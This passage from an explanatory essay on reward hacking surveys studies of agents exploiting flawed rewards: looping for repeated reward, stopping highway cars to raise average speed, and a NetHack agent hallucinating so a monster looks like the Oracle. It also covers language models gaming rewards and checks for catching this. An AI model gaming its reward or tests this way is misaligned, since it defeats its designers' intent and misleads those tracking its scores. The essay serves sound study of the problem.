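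In one of them, the participant gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.5 per step. By a rough calculation without discounting, travelling between food and water averages about 0.6 per step if they are 3 steps apart, but only about 0.4 if they are 9 steps apart. At 9 steps, the best policy is to drink forever. The participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water.

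Booth and colleagues trace most of these mistakes to participants' habit of ranking the four conditions by how good each was and turning the ranking into numbers. Participants did this in 83% of the sessions, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Knox and Stone had seen the same short-sightedness in the untrained people who praised and punished their agents.

The second finding was that participants fitted their rewards to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest placement, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "better" was only four extra non-hungry steps per episode, but some differences were much larger. With one algorithm, a participant's discarded reward gave about 28 non-hungry steps per episode and the submitted one gave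 0.2.

In a larger computer experiment that supports the same conclusion, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did at the task during training, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated. A reward's success in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another, and a designer who changes the algorithm or the discount factor has to test the reward again.

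This was one simple task, and people given more than an hour might have caught their errors. But a robot's reward usually has more than four numbers, and few robots work in a space small enough for anyone to calculate the best policy.

### Checks before and during training

A designer can look for loops before training by listing every event that earns reward and asking how the agent could make it happen again and what it would lose by doing so. The designer can then write three short scripts and compare their returns. One repeats the cycle for a whole episode, one only finishes the task, and one loops and then finishes just before the time limit, which was the plan that earned the sorting robot the most without discounting. The scripts have to use the same discount factor and time limit as the training run, because changing either can change which script earns the most.

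Scripts test only the loops that somebody has thought of. A designer might well think of a robot taking an object back out of its bin, but probably not of a Lego robot reversing by alternating its turns. In a small simulated task, a program can calculate the best policy for the reward, as Booth and colleagues did, and so find loops that nobody imagined. They also mention a 2021 method by He and Dragan that finds environments where a reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer.

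During training, the designer can record task success, completion time and how often each rewarded event occurs, separately from the reward. The success rate alone can hide a loop, as it did when the sorting robot finished at the last minute.

Recordings can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to count. The episodes with the highest returns and those that run to the time limit are worth watching first. But people can misjudge what they see. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2017 experiment in which people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The experimenters added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

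| Check | What supports it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the best policy in every layout | Booth and colleagues found 16 faulty rewards this way | Needs a small, fully known task |
| Compare a scripted loop with finishing | The arithmetic of returns, and practitioners' advice | Covers only loops that somebody imagined |
| Count repeated events | Metoyer's maze experiments, where counts exposed the farming | Somebody has to choose the events |
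| Record success and time separately | Practitioners' advice, and individual cases | The success detector can be wrong too |
| Watch recordings | Individual cases, such as the circling boat | Slow, and people can be fooled |

The planned experiments in the table show that a check can expose a bad reward. They did not compare designers who used the check with designers who didn't, so they can't show how many failures it would prevent. Much of the other evidence is expert opinion. In his lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, for instance, Brad Knox treats finding misalignment in a reward as a separate topic and lists shaping, trial and error, and discounting as separate causes. The check in *CriticHack*, which scores a starting policy's attempts before training, has a better record of prediction, but the researchers tested it on robots that handled the wrong object,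 not on loops.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for *inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. This method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) explains it with the example of a self-driving car. A designer who has only clear weather in mind may forget to make the car slow down on wet roads. The program estimates how likely each possible true reward is, given that a sensible designer wrote this one for clear weather. If the program also plans cautiously, the car slows down in the rain.

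The calculation assumes that designers usually write rewards that work where they test them:

P(written reward | true reward, environment) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned)

Here "true reward earned" is how much true reward the robot would earn by following the written reward in that environment. A large β means the designer rarely makes mistakes. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

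Suppose the sorting robot's designer wrote "one point per placement" for a simulation in which bins lock after each placement. In that simulation, one point per placement and one point per object always give the same total, so the written reward is equally good evidence for both. If the program considered them equally likely at the start, it still does when the robot moves to bins that don't lock. With one object left, a bonus of 10 and γ = 0.99, the returns are:

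| Plan | If the designer meant one point per placement | If the designer meant one point per object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Loop forever | 24.4 | 0 | 12.2 |

A robot that maximises its average return across the possible rewards still loops, while one that plans for the worst case finishes, because finishing returns 10.8 whichever reward the designer meant. The robot therefore has to be cautious about the reward as well as uncertain about it. If nobody had included "one point per object" among the possibilities, neither robot would have had a reason to stop looping.

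Ratner and colleagues used the same idea to make rewards easier to write. The designer writes a separate reward for each test environment, and each reward only has to work in its own environment. The program then uses all of them to calculate how probable each possible true reward is. In one study, 30 online workers adjusted sliders until a robot's path through a grid matched a target path. A second study used a seven-jointed robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects.

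Across the two studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all of them. It also reduced *regret*, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, by 69.8% in new environments. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered. Otherwise the two approaches did about equally well.

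The difficulty in these path-planning tasks was balancing several aims, so the results don't show whether the method prevents farming. Ratner and colleagues also planned with the average reward, which would not have stopped the sorting robot. A newer method, in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards that are all sufficiently correlated with the true one.

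### Why a passed test is not a proof

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can safely optimise a proxy. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some pair of policies, π and π′, comes out in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is a policy's average return. The proxy and true rewards are *unhackable* if switching from one policy to another can never raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

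In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy leaves out two rooms and gives a point only for the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is the reverse of the owner's ranking. If it leaves out only the kitchen and gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the omission is harmless, because the proxy and the owner never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

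But this holds only if the robot never chooses at random. If it can, even the better proxy is hackable. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, every day, while another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on a random nine days out of ten. The proxy gives the first policy 1 point a day and the second 0.9, but the owner gets 1 from the first and 1.9 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general rule. If a set of policies contains an *open set*, meaning a region where every small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set, then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The set of all policies contains such a region, as do the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of policies that rarely act at random, so the theorem still applies if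 a designer ignores bad or erratic behaviour.

A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Under any one reward function, the return therefore rises at a constant rate in one direction as those frequencies change. If that direction differs between two reward functions, some change to the policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

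The result changes when the set of policies is finite. If at least two of the policies behave differently, there is always some proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward or giving every policy the same return. The policies that never act at random form such a set when the task has finitely many states and actions, as the cleaning example illustrates. A proxy of this kind therefore exists for a robot limited to such a set, but the one its designer wrote may still be hackable.

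A designer can test only a finite number of policies. The proxy may rank all of them correctly and still rank an untested pair in the wrong order. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem when it meets the theorem's conditions, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict, writing that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". With the proxy that ignores the kitchen, the highest-scoring policies all clean the attic and the bedroom, so the owner loses one clean room at worst. The pair of policies that a proxy ranks in the wrong order may also involve behaviour that training would never produce. The paper's results cover only tasks with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that don't depend on history.

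A learned reward can have a low error on its test data and still produce a policy with high regret, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. This happens mainly because training moves the agent into situations that were rare in the data. They also prove that a sufficiently low error limits the regret, so accuracy tests still have some value.

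### When better agents do worse

An agent's ability partly determines whether it learns to exploit a flawed reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in four simulations: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward separately.

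In five of the nine cases, larger networks led to a lower true reward. In four of those five the drop was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. They also varied training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations in individual simulations, and more ability again tended to lower the true reward.

In one traffic simulation, an agent controls cars that have to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward favours short journeys, and the proxy favours a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the merging cars. If 20 cars are travelling at 10 metres per second and letting one more merge slows everyone to 9, the average speed is 9. If the merging car stops instead, the average is 200/21, or about 9.5, so the proxy reward is higher even though the stopped car never finishes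 its journey. The agent earns this reward again at every step that the car stands still, much like the robot that held its plug just short of the socket.

A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have approved this proxy. Checking whether the two rewards usually rise together would not have helped much either, since they were positively correlated in most cases, even among trained agents. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they reported did poorly on at least one of the five tasks.

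The count of five calls for some caution. The researchers chose flawed proxies on purpose, so the count doesn't estimate how often designers go wrong. In the diabetes case, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only because the true reward was the cost of treatment. In Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded staying alive while shooting little worked better with larger networks, because they flew more skilfully and passed more checkpoints. However, some agents exploited a simulator bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level.

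A search found no direct repetition of these experiments. Later studies of language models address the same question and disagree about the direction:

- *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size. The rate was 48% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 65% for one with 14 billion.
- *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put such models into simple grid worlds. Training widened the gap between the visible reward and a hidden safety score at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.
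- *SpecBench* (2026) found smaller gaps in stronger coding agents, though even the strongest still had one. Nearly all the agents did well on the tests they could see, and only hidden tests separated them.
- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that with its improved reward, the hacking rate was 25.5% for a model with 2 billion parameters and 11.9% for one with 32 billion. With a weaker reward, the larger model's rate was 18.3%.

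These results are easier to reconcile if ability helps an agent both find exploits and do the task. Dharna and colleagues describe a case from Minecraft that shows the second effect. An agent could open the recipe book and close the inventory at the right moment to make an item appear without crafting it. The program rewarded this as if the item were real, but the agent couldn't use it to make anything else. Agents with general training on human play relied on the shortcut and never learned to make even a wooden pickaxe. Agents trained further on the first minutes of human games crafted real items, which let them make better tools and earn more reward.

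In Minecraft, doing the task properly earned more than the shortcut, so a better agent had a reason to give up the shortcut, but on the highway, stopping the car earned more than merging, so greater ability made things worse. Whether finishing earns more than repeating therefore matters more than the size of the network.

### An agent that hallucinated its goal

Testing also reveals little about whether agents can exploit a reward that none has managed to earn. In one NetHack task, the agent receives 50 points for standing next to the Oracle, a character several levels down. The reward is so rare that earlier methods had made no meaningful progress without human demonstrations. Nobody had seen an agent exploit the reward, or even collect it regularly.

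*Motif* (2023) describes an agent that did. Its designers had a language model compare pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and say which was the better sign. They trained a second reward on those preferences and added it to the 50 points. The agent then completed the task in about 30% of episodes. (Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%.)

The researchers looked at how the agent played and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold, ate it and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like other characters. Then it stayed close to a monster without attacking. If the agent survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program recorded a success.

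Here the success rate could not be used to check the reward, because both relied on the same faulty detector. A record of the dungeon level would have exposed the problem at once, since the Oracle never appears on the first level. The designers fixed this by counting a success only when the agent was not hallucinating. The agent could still solve that version, though less often.

The agent needed only one false success, so this was not farming, and even thorough testing for loops would not have revealed the hallucination. The designers had protected the second reward against loops by dividing the reward for each message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode. A message's second appearance earned an eighth of the first, and even endless repeats would bring the total to only about 1.2 times the first reward. When the designers removed this rule in another task, the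 agent got into endless loops of trying to use objects that its controls didn't allow it to use.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that no environment should be assumed free of exploits, because a better explorer may find one that earlier agents missed. The evidence supports this, but exploration wasn't the only factor. D'Oro, in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, stresses that each reward produced acceptable behaviour alone and that the trick emerged only when the team combined them. The trick also depended on how the team worded the language model's prompt. With a prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent learned to descend the dungeon and find the real Oracle. A team that had used that prompt might have declared the reward sound.

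### Are these just selected bugs?

A sceptic could reply that people collected these stories because they were surprising, and that most ended with a small fix. On this view, the stories describe ordinary software bugs and don't support any conclusion about robots in general.

Several researchers who take reward hacking seriously concede part of this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the known examples as typically "benign but unintended behavior". Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, rates the signal for language models as consistent but weak. The main doubt is whether the behaviour would arise outside artificial experiments.

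But selection can't explain the experiments with a fixed number of runs. All of Knox and Stone's undiscounted agents failed, as did all of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents that earned reward for progress in one direction only. At least in small simulations, agents reliably get caught in a loop once the reward contains one.

Booth and colleagues come closest to showing how often designers write such a reward. Their participants were trying to get the reward right, with a cash bonus for the best agents, and 16 of 30 got it wrong. Some of those mistakes may not have been loops, and participants had only an hour, less time than a robotics team would have.

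Dharna and colleagues point out that unrelated methods produce similar exploits. In the 1990s, simulated creatures evolved for speed grew tall and simply fell over, and reinforcement learning later produced closely related body shapes. A six-legged robot trained with an evolutionary method learned to move upside down without using its feet, and a simulated humanoid trained decades after the first creatures learned to travel on its hips. These similarities suggest that the exploits are not just mistakes in particular programs.

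Flaws in a reward are harder to detect than ordinary bugs. Most bugs lower a program's measured performance, so somebody notices. When an agent exploits a flaw in its reward, the score the designer is watching goes up, and training makes the exploit more common.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that any simple reward leaves out much of what people want, and that strong optimisation pushes a model towards whatever the reward leaves out. They call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of this. Their survey is about language and image models, and "inevitable" is too strong for robots. Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies that were flawed by design, and four of them did not lower the true reward. Google's waste-sorting robots earned a reward that they could not farm within an episode.

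The sceptic is on firmer ground about physical robots, since most of the counts come from grids and games.
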